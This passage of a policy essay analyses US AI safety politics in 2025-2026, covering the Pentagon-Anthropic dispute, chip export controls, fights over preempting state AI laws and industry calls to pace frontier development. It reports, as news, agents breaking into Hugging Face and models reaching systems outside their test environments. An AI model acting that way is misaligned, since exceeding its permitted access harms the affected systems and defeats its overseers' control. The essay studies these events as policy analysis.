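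Many retired officials took Anthropic's side. The court docket lists briefs from former secretaries of the armed services and former senior national security officials. The only outside brief it lists for the Pentagon is Thayer's. Leon Panetta, a former director of the CIA, also supported the request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. But these officials no longer hold power, so their dissent doesn't count as an elite division.

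The more important division was among AI companies. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and the department later expanded its work with Google and xAI. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, Hegseth would have had to accept them, compel a company to drop them or go without the best models. We can't know which he would have chosen, but having other vendors made it much easier for him to refuse the limits.

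### The NSA and Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, five weeks after the designation. Ten days later, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on it. *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA.

Parts of the NSA then lost access to the newer Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. Baton Rouge Post's *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool*, which reprints a Russian state outlet's summary of a *New York Times* report, links the loss to that month's export restrictions on Anthropic. If that is right, the NSA lost the model because the government was trying to keep it from foreigners,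 not because of Hegseth's designation. The cutoff may not have lasted. Antipov (2026), in *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*, claimed in August that the NSA was secretly testing Mythos on Russian, Chinese, North Korean and Iranian networks, but the article appeared on a Russian security site and is weak evidence.

Secrecy makes this hard to check. Even Judge Lin's ruling cites news reports for the NSA's use of Mythos. The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's dealings with AI companies (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

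The NSA's use of Mythos is also not enough to show that the agency opposed the designation or that its department was divided. The NSA may have had Hegseth's permission, or it may have considered a hacking tool under its own control less risky than a model built into weapons planning.

The NSA's interest in Mythos came too late to prevent the designation and didn't stop the Pentagon from removing Claude afterward, but it did help Anthropic in court. Judge Lin thought that officials who truly feared sabotage would not be discussing how to use the company's newest model in sensitive work. But the case concerned how the government may treat a supplier, and neither court created a rule about autonomous weapons or surveillance. Any split within the security establishment therefore did not produce a safety measure in this dispute.

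### The response in Congress

After Anthropic lost its contract limits, Pentagon policy still required appropriate human judgment over the use of force. A defense secretary can rewrite that policy, so several senators wanted to put limits into law. Elissa Slotkin, a former CIA analyst, wrote one bill, and Chris Coons and Jack Reed wrote another. Together, the bills addressed AI in surveillance, autonomous weapons and nuclear launch.

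All three are Democrats, so their disagreement with a Republican administration is ordinary party conflict rather than a division within a camp. Their party was in the minority, but they held useful positions, since Reed was the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee and Coons held the same rank on the subcommittee that funds the Pentagon.

The most promising route for such limits is the defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Opponents of state AI laws have tried to add preemption to it for the same reason. Congress was still working on the 2026 bill in early December, so no part of either proposal had become law through it.

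Nuclear launch is easier to agree on than surveillance or autonomous weapons. The defense act that Congress passed in December 2024 already made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision, though the policy has no penalty attached. Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons would restrict things the military may want to do, which probably makes them harder to pass.

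### Chip export controls

Export controls are a better test of the claim about elite divisions, because companies must obey them and officials have fought over them for years. The Commerce Department requires a license to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The main purpose is to hold back China's military and AI industry. The license requirement is therefore only partly a safety measure, but it limits who can train a frontier model.

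Security hawks in both parties believe that every advanced chip sold to China helps its armed forces. Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, and David Sacks argue that banning the sales gives the Chinese market to Huawei and makes China less dependent on American technology. The hawks' argument weakens and Nvidia's becomes more plausible as Chinese factories get closer to making enough good chips of their own. Nvidia also has a financial interest in the debate, since it would earn billions of dollars if policymakers accepted its argument.

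Trump has changed sides more than once. In April 2025 his administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits. In July, after Trump met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration promised to grant the licenses. That fall, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials persuaded Trump not to allow sales of a newer chip, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed officials. In December Trump allowed sales of the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The split therefore delayed some sales and allowed others, depending largely on who had persuaded Trump.

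Congress tried to settle the matter in 2025 with the GAIN AI Act, a bill by Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren. It would have made chip companies serve American customers before selling to China. The Senate included it in its defense bill. Microsoft, a major chip buyer, supported the idea, while Nvidia and Sacks opposed it. Negotiators left the act out of the final defense bill that December.

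Nvidia disagreed with one of its largest customers, and Republican senators disagreed with a Republican White House, so the prediction is again mixed. But the Senate had already agreed to the text, so opposition from the White House and Nvidia is the most likely reason it failed.

A stricter control did take effect on November 19, 2026. It requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting access abroad to Nvidia chips they could not import. *The Business Times* cited unnamed sources who said that Moonshot, a leading Chinese lab, expected to wait at least a year between major releases if it lost this access completely.

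Agreement explains the rule at least as well as a victory for the hawks in a divided government does. In January, the House had passed a bill against the same loophole by a wide bipartisan margin. Commerce could then act without waiting for the Senate. The long quarrel over selling chips to China came before the rule, but there is little evidence that the quarrel made the rule possible.

Congress was considering even stricter chip controls for the defense bill in early December. *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, an article in *The Washington Sun* (2026), reports that supporters want the president's agreement before they act, even when they have won over the armed services committees and much of both parties, because a Senate majority was not enough in 2025.

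## How split parties affected the drive to override state AI laws

If Congress stopped states from regulating AI, SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws would lose their force. A split among a measure's supporters should still hurt the measure, but this one would limit safety laws, so a split should protect those laws instead of endangering them. In the invented example, if Congress were debating a ban on state bills like Senator Okafor's, Okafor would want the ban's supporters to disagree with each other.

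Republicans, who held the White House and both chambers of Congress in 2025 and 2026, have led the drive to override state AI laws. They mainly argue that companies can't follow fifty sets of rules and still compete with China. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 AI bills introduced by state legislators in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The association also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

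The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is fair for a company that sells hiring software or chatbots in every state. It is weaker for frontier developers, because only three states have frontier safety laws and those laws are very similar.

### How the moratorium reached the Senate

Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill. Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) estimates that it would have halted more than 1,000 bills in state legislatures. The House passed the budget bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, without a separate vote on the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterward that she hadn't known the provision was there and would have voted no, which would have defeated the bill.

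The Senate's Byrd rule required everything in the bill to affect the federal budget, so Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a condition on federal money. States that regulated AI would lose subsidies for broadband and AI infrastructure. This satisfied the Senate's parliamentarian but created new opponents. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that campaigners warned states they could lose access to the whole $42 billion federal broadband program, not just the $500 million of new money in the bill.

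### Why Republicans disagreed

| Republican group | Leading figures | Position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| State officials | Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other governors | Against | States should keep the power to make their own laws |
| Social conservatives | Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, religious groups | Against, but open to a deal | Protecting children online |
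| Populists | Steve Bannon, the lawyer Mike Davis, Greene | Against | Distrust of large technology companies |
| Technology allies | Cruz, David Sacks | In favor | National rules and competition with China |

These groups overlap. Blackburn also wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy a musician's voice, and Greene also objected on behalf of the states. Some Republican senators were mainly worried about broadband money, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025).

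An exemption could satisfy someone who cared about child safety or country music, but it could do little for the governors, who objected to losing power, and probably nothing for Bannon, who thought technology companies were getting an amnesty.

Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 attorneys general and the 17 Republican governors as opponents of the moratorium. The attorneys general, who included Republicans, wrote to Congress on May 16, so the split in the party was on record early enough to meet the thirty-day cutoff of June 1. The governors' letter and Greene's objection came later.

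### The deal that lasted a day

On Sunday, June 29, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a compromise that would shorten the moratorium from ten years to five and exempt laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a Politico report that Blackburn also hoped the deal would help her Kids Online Safety Act, which had to get through Cruz's committee.

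That night the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, published an analysis of the text. Even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A chatbot company could have argued in court that almost any effective child safety rule imposed such a burden. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday, while Bannon and Davis called Blackburn's office. By that night Blackburn had abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in an amendment to remove the moratorium entirely.

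The legal analysis and the phone calls reached Blackburn's office on the same day, so timing can't show which mattered more. She said there were "problems with the language", which suggests the analysis did. But according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, she also said that no compromise had been found that would protect governors, state legislators and attorneys general. Senators often have more than one reason for a decision, and citing a loophole is convenient when allies are angry about the deal itself.

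Cruz blamed "outside interests", including China, Gavin Newsom and a teachers' union leader. Brown and O'Brien (2025) point out in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that he did not mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had opposed him.

### Unity or a bandwagon?

The Senate voted 99–1 for Blackburn's amendment shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1. Cruz voted for it too. The only senator to vote against it was Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the broader budget bill and had just announced that he would not run again.

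Most of the apparent unity in the result probably came from senators joining the winning side. Cruz told the Senate that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter" and suggested a voice vote, which would have left no record of who supported what. Blackburn asked for a recorded one. By then nobody could save the moratorium, so a Republican who voted for it would have annoyed governors and parents at home and gained nothing. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media noted that only hours earlier it had seemed the moratorium might survive. Cruz claimed that the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept supporting it.

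Cruz had an interest in saying so, but a few senators could plausibly have decided the matter. The Senate had 53 Republicans, and four of them could remove the moratorium by voting with all 47 members of the Democratic caucus. Blackburn was one, EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) lists Susan Collins of Maine as another sponsor of the amendment, and Josh Hawley of Missouri had promised to fight the moratorium. Opponents needed only one more Republican, and several others were uneasy. Republican leaders also had little reason to spend effort defending the moratorium, because the budget bill was so close to failing that it passed later that day only with the vice president's tie-breaking vote.

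At least a handful of Republicans truly opposed the moratorium, but probably far fewer than the 52 who voted against it. Within days of the vote, several of the party's leaders were looking for another way to pass preemption.

If all 53 Republican senators had supported the moratorium, it would have stayed in the bill, so the split was decisive. It also worked in the predicted direction, and no other case so far fits the claim about elite divisions as well. But Transformer argues that this was a victory for opponents of big technology companies rather than for AI safety, and that a moratorium covering only laws like SB 1047 would probably have passed. Blackburn's actions support this view, since she was willing to settle once she thought children and musicians were protected, and she had not asked for an exemption for laws about catastrophic risks.

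### The defense bill

In November 2025 Republicans tried again to override state AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. This time they wanted to do it through the annual defense bill, and Trump supported them. They dropped the plan in early December. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called the proposal "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

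Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that had also fought the moratorium, credited the defeat to a bipartisan coalition of state lawmakers, parents, religious leaders and unions. Republican divisions mattered less here than in July because a defense bill, unlike a budget bill, generally needs 60 votes in the Senate. A united Democratic caucus could have blocked preemption even if every Republican had wanted it. The failure is consistent with the claim, but party conflict explains it just as well.

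### What the December order could do

On December 11, 2025, days after the attempt to use the defense bill failed, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving federal broadband program money left over after paying for networks.

A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution, for instance by burdening interstate commerce too heavily, or that it conflicts with an existing federal statute. Congress had twice declined to pass a statute that would have made such cases easy to win.

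The threat to withhold money can work without a lawsuit, because a governor who wants rural broadband may prefer not to test it. But agencies can put conditions on grants only within the limits Congress has set. A state could point out that the Senate had voted 99–1 to remove a very similar condition five months earlier. Courts usually give little weight to failed proposals, so this argument would help more in politics than in court.

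The order did not stop Democratic governors from signing AI bills. Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days later, and JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law the following July. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's Ned Lamont to veto a broad AI bill. Lamont had stopped an earlier bill in 2024 by threatening a veto, but he signed this one.

The administration had more success with its own party. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, introduced a frontier AI bill in 2026. The White House called it unfixable in a letter, and the bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator and will take that seat. Many things can decide a local race, but defying the White House on AI evidently did not end his career in a very Republican state.

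### A trade for child safety laws

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". By June it was offering a trade, according to an Axios report relayed in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). The package would block state AI laws for three years. In exchange, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal age verification requirement, and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people against unauthorized digital copies of their voice and appearance.

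Senator Blackburn was leading work on the text. A year after killing the moratorium, she was writing a version of it that included what she had wanted from Cruz. This confirms that social conservatives had objected more to the terms of preemption than to the idea. If all of them had accepted the trade, the governors and Bannon would have lost their most useful allies in the Senate.

The package also drew new opposition from free speech groups, because age verification can require adults to identify themselves before reading lawful material. The package was not a budget measure, so it would have needed Democratic votes. Congress had not passed it by late November.

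### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a different trade. They released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which combined preemption with federal safety rules. Two other Republicans and two other Democrats joined them, including Scott Peters, a Democrat who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047.

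Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft with duties much like those in California's SB 53. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, and the draft uses California's revenue threshold and its figures for catastrophic risk. The penalties are much higher, at up to $1 million per day instead of per violation.

The draft would also go further than any state on audits. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) explains that CAISI, the government's AI testing center, would leave NIST, receive $100 million a year and license independent auditors. CAISI could also write rules on auditors' conflicts of interest and revoke their licenses. In Illinois, auditors will check whether a company follows its own plan. Under the draft, they would also judge whether the company's precautions were adequate. The Office of Rep.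 Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) defines acceptable precautions partly by the benefits expected from a model, which leaves auditors a lot of room for judgment.

Bullock, who works at the institute whose analysis had undermined the Cruz–Blackburn deal, finds two serious gaps in the draft. It doesn't make clear what happens to a company whose precautions fail an audit. It also protects whistleblowers only if they report a violation of federal law, so an employee who reported something dangerous but legal would have no protection.

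### What the draft would have preempted

The proposal would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have enforced laws on the use of AI and laws that apply to every industry. A document from Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the national version.

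Bullock doubts some commentators' view that the preemption would reach only those three laws and similar ones, because courts tend to look at what a state law does rather than how it is worded. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law already governed. A judge could similarly decide that a chatbot law regulates development if a company can comply only by retraining its model.

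On this reading, the draft would also have overridden a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and possibly an Idaho law on chatbots. That might have reopened the Republican split of 2025. Bullock worries most about laws that states have not yet written. As models become more capable, legislators may want stricter rules in 2027 or 2028, and the draft would have prevented them from passing any.

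### Opposition from both parties and from safety groups

On the day of the release, the House Democrats' AI commission said that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Ted Lieu of California, one of its leaders, agreed with Trahan that regulation was urgent but thought she had not built enough support. Lieu says in Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) that the commission will have its own framework by the end of the year, ready for a Democratic majority. He and Trahan disagreed about tactics as much as substance. She wanted a deal with Republicans while they held power, but he had reason to wait until Democrats had a majority.

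The American Civil Liberties Union and the AFL-CIO, the country's largest labor federation, also opposed the preemption clause. This made Trahan's position harder because her party depends on both groups. Americans for Responsible Innovation had run advertisements in her home state before the draft came out.

Republican leaders wanted preemption but not Obernolte's version. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said he would look to Brett Guthrie's Energy and Commerce Committee for a bill instead. This may have been a dispute over jurisdiction, but Scalise also stressed that he opposed anything that would prevent innovation, and Obernolte's draft would have regulated the largest AI companies more strictly than any state did. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry groups also opposed the draft.

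Safety advocates agreed that the preemption was too broad but differed on what to do about it. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preempting the states a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risks and loss of control, but still opposed the trade. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but harmful on balance as written, and he wanted to fix it. He thought most of the AI safety community would support the bill or stay neutral if preemption covered only the subjects that the federal rules covered.

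Bullock argues for a deal on the grounds that the federal government will have to handle the most serious AI risks anyway, and that building an agency able to do so takes years. Without a statute, officials will improvise, as they did with the export controls on Fable 5. The argument for waiting is that states have passed laws much more easily than Congress has. A weak federal law could therefore last long after its three-year term if Congress renewed the preemption without strengthening the rules.

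### From a ceiling to a floor

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It keeps the transparency reports and audits from the draft, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office quoted nine organizations praising it.

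This was close to the narrow preemption that Transformer had bet would pass. It had not passed by late November, which is weak evidence against the bet. Four months is a short time for any bill, and most bills in Congress fail whether or not their supporters disagree.

On November 19, about two weeks after Democrats won the House, Trahan released a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", meaning that the federal rules would be a minimum and any state law that protects people more would still apply. Ten days later, she had not published the full text.

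The change addresses Carson's complaint that the June draft turned a floor into a ceiling. It also removes most of what the industry wanted from a federal law, since a company would still have to follow the strictest state's law. Obernolte, who spent months looking for a Democrat willing to accept preemption, would give up most of what he had gained. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January.

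### How AI policy became partisan

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff ask why early state AI laws attracted support from both parties and why that support later weakened. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 legislative offices in 44 states answered. They combined the answers with four case studies of AI regulations that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois enacted between 2019 and 2022.

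They identify four things that can turn a new issue into a party fight:

- how people define the problem;
- which policy tools they propose;
- who takes part;
- which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to.

Legislators in both parties supported AI rules at first, even some fairly controversial ones. AI was not yet a partisan issue, lawmakers deferred to academics, and affected industries wanted workable rules. Sponsors could also choose which policy area to place a bill in, a tactic the study calls subsystem shopping. For example, the same concern about biased software might divide legislators in a debate on policing but not in one on insurance.

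The parties found it harder to cooperate as AI became associated with subjects they already disagreed on, lobbying became more coordinated, and proposals moved from studying AI to restricting it.

The study is better evidence for the cooperation than for its decline. Its survey ended before ChatGPT was released, only about 2% of those invited took part, and its case studies cover only bills that passed, which excludes any that died in a party fight. The trend is also uneven, since the Illinois House passed its frontier safety law in 2026 with no votes against.

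Subsystem shopping still describes the moratorium fight well. Opponents tied the dispute over technology to children, country music and states' rights, on which many Republicans already had firm views. Cruz tried to tie it to "woke AI" and Newsom, which would have made it an ordinary partisan issue, but by then Blackburn had withdrawn her support. Those seeking to override state laws used the opponents' method in 2026, when they offered child safety laws.

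If preemption becomes a party-line issue, fewer Republicans will defect as Blackburn did. A united Republican majority could then pass it in a budget bill without Democratic votes. That risk to state laws will fall in January, when Democrats take control of the House, and divisions among Democrats will matter more. Lieu and Trahan will have to agree on how much to concede for Republican votes, because a federal safety law will still need some of those votes in the Senate, as well as Trump's signature.

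## Agreement among the leading AI companies in late 2026

In May 2026 Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg spoke to President Trump shortly before he called off the signing of a voluntary AI order. Four months later both men signed a safety accord at the White House, and by then Musk had also backed a call to slow AI development. The leading American AI companies were closer to agreement than at any point in the fights over SB 1047 and SB 53. Yet by early December Congress had passed no AI safety law. If a divided industry were the main obstacle to such laws, growing agreement should have helped to pass one. These months are therefore the hardest to explain with a simple version of the claim that elite divisions determine whether AI safety laws pass.

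### The calls to slow down

On July 28, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self improvement*, count more than 1,300 signatories from every frontier company in the country. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given country or group of countries build AI above a set level of capability. The employees don't count as elites here, because none of them can make commitments on behalf of a company, but the official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts posted messages supporting the letter.

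Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helped to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was July's break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents acted like a "fanatically devoted collective". Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

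The plan had three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they could check its promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately but warned that parts of the second were legally difficult and would need government support.

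Sam Altman replied within hours. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes him as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and promising evaluators the same access at OpenAI. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis and Musk backed the general direction.

Washington was less enthusiastic. David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks refused to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and opposed an approval process that would override product liability. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, also said the labs didn't need Congress to slow down. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that Johnson said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had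 the solution", but first wanted a summit of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the labs. Trump blamed the warnings on "negative forces".

Sacks's advice is hard to follow because a company that slows down alone loses customers to companies that don't, while companies that slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. Within a week, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division over an alleged agreement to slow development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). But Sacks was right that each company could take smaller steps by itself, as Anthropic later did.

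### The White House accord and its deadlines

Trump brought the leaders of six companies together on September 29. Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg signed the White House accord alongside Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

Mascellino describes four layers of control that the companies promised. Each company would monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team would check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator would check it independently. An independent committee of the board would receive their reports and make sure the company fixed any problems. The promise about hacking addressed something that had already happened, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed tests in which models reached systems outside the test environment.

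The accord's supporters disagreed about its purpose. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

The accord's auditors can report a problem to the board, but no regulator has to act on it. The political scientist David Karpf had already pointed out this weakness in Amodei's evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can punish a bank.

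The White House announced two deadlines on December 3: December 31 for safety teams and outside auditors, and January 31 for minimum standards. Neither has legal force, but a company may still be reluctant to miss one because the administration can hurt it in other ways, as it did when export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline.

### The proposals of November 30

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five elements of a possible federal law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

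- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test the models, and the government could block training and releases that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
- A much more capable model could not help build the next one until a waiting period had passed.
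- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days for the waiting period. Anthropic voluntarily adopted 14 days. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thinks this would still interrupt the loop in which each model immediately improves the next. The company also delayed training its next model by six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei still opposed stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

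On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit. As Reece notes, Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman are more concerned with how much smarter than people it gets. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that week that "there is no path forward without regulation".

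VandeHei and Allen list no new statement from Meta, Nvidia or Musk. They also report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think it is no longer safe to release their companies' most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. These employees want to go further than their leaders have proposed.

### What remained in dispute

Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that the industry should limit the pace of development and let outsiders check its work, but they agreed much less on what form the limits should take.

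| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties | A law should require risk assessments, tests and evaluators | Labs should agree on shared limits |
| Power to block a model | The government should have it | The evaluator in its June plan can't block a release |
| Measure of capability | Perplexity misses too much | Perplexity |
| State laws | States should mostly be free to go further than federal law | In 2025, asked California to accept compliance with EU or federal rules instead |
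| Antitrust protection | A narrow waiver for safety talks | Safety work need not wait for a waiver |

The disagreement about blocking models dates from June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's evaluator with Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, for a regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's that could block or reverse a release. Anthropic also wanted limits on this power, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* warns against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". The companies may disagree less in private. After months of conversations with labs and officials, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *Behind the Curtain* that most major labs would accept a body with the power to shut down dangerous models, as long as it covered all their rivals. He did not attribute this view to specific companies, so any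 of them could easily retreat from it.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Perplexity is attractive because it reduces a model's progress to one number. But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that using it would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practicing tasks for rewards.

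Kaplan's objection is serious because such practice could make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, so this dispute may be easier to settle than the one about blocking. Until the companies or a regulator settle it, Congress can't easily write a speed limit or a ceiling into law.

### Investors, small developers and the campaign groups

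Investors remained the main opponents within the technology industry. Trump's allies in venture capital saw the warnings as a cynical attempt by the biggest labs to lock in favorable rules, according to Basu. Companies that adapt small models for business customers or publish their models' weights also have reason to worry, because they could end up with obligations that the largest labs designed for themselves.

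The same conflict had already produced rival campaign groups. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favors light national rules, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Its biggest backers were Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and Brockman's wife, Anna. The group's first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act.

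Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, founded Public First in 2025 to support candidates who want AI safeguards. They hoped to raise about $50 million, and Anthropic gave $20 million to the group's political arm in February 2026. The $50 million target was less than half of what Public First's rival had raised before the election year began.

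Brockman had helped fund the campaign against a leading sponsor of state AI safety laws before signing the accord and calling for limits on superintelligence. These positions can be consistent, since someone can want national or international limits and still dislike state laws. But a company gives up much less by agreeing that AI is dangerous than by agreeing on which candidates to elect.

### Three plans for legislation

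Members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). A narrow plan from Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, seemed best placed to pass. It would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. Thune decides which bills reach the Senate floor, so scheduling a vote should not have been the obstacle. Yet Politico had already reported on September 11 that the bill faced an impasse.

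Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed to ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. The proposal went far beyond what the companies had requested and had no realistic prospect of passing in a Republican Congress. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Sanders was still urging both chambers to act after the midterms and that AI bills were still waiting in committee.

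Anthropic had been quietly circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. Under the draft, evaluators would not have needed a license, and the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the company called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

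Amodei's November principles were stronger on each of these points. Under them, the government would license outside testers and could block models through an administrative process. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling". Either the backlash changed the company's position, or the draft was a compromise meant to win Republican votes. A revised draft will show which of the two Anthropic is prepared to lobby for, the principles or the original draft.

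### Was it regulatory capture?

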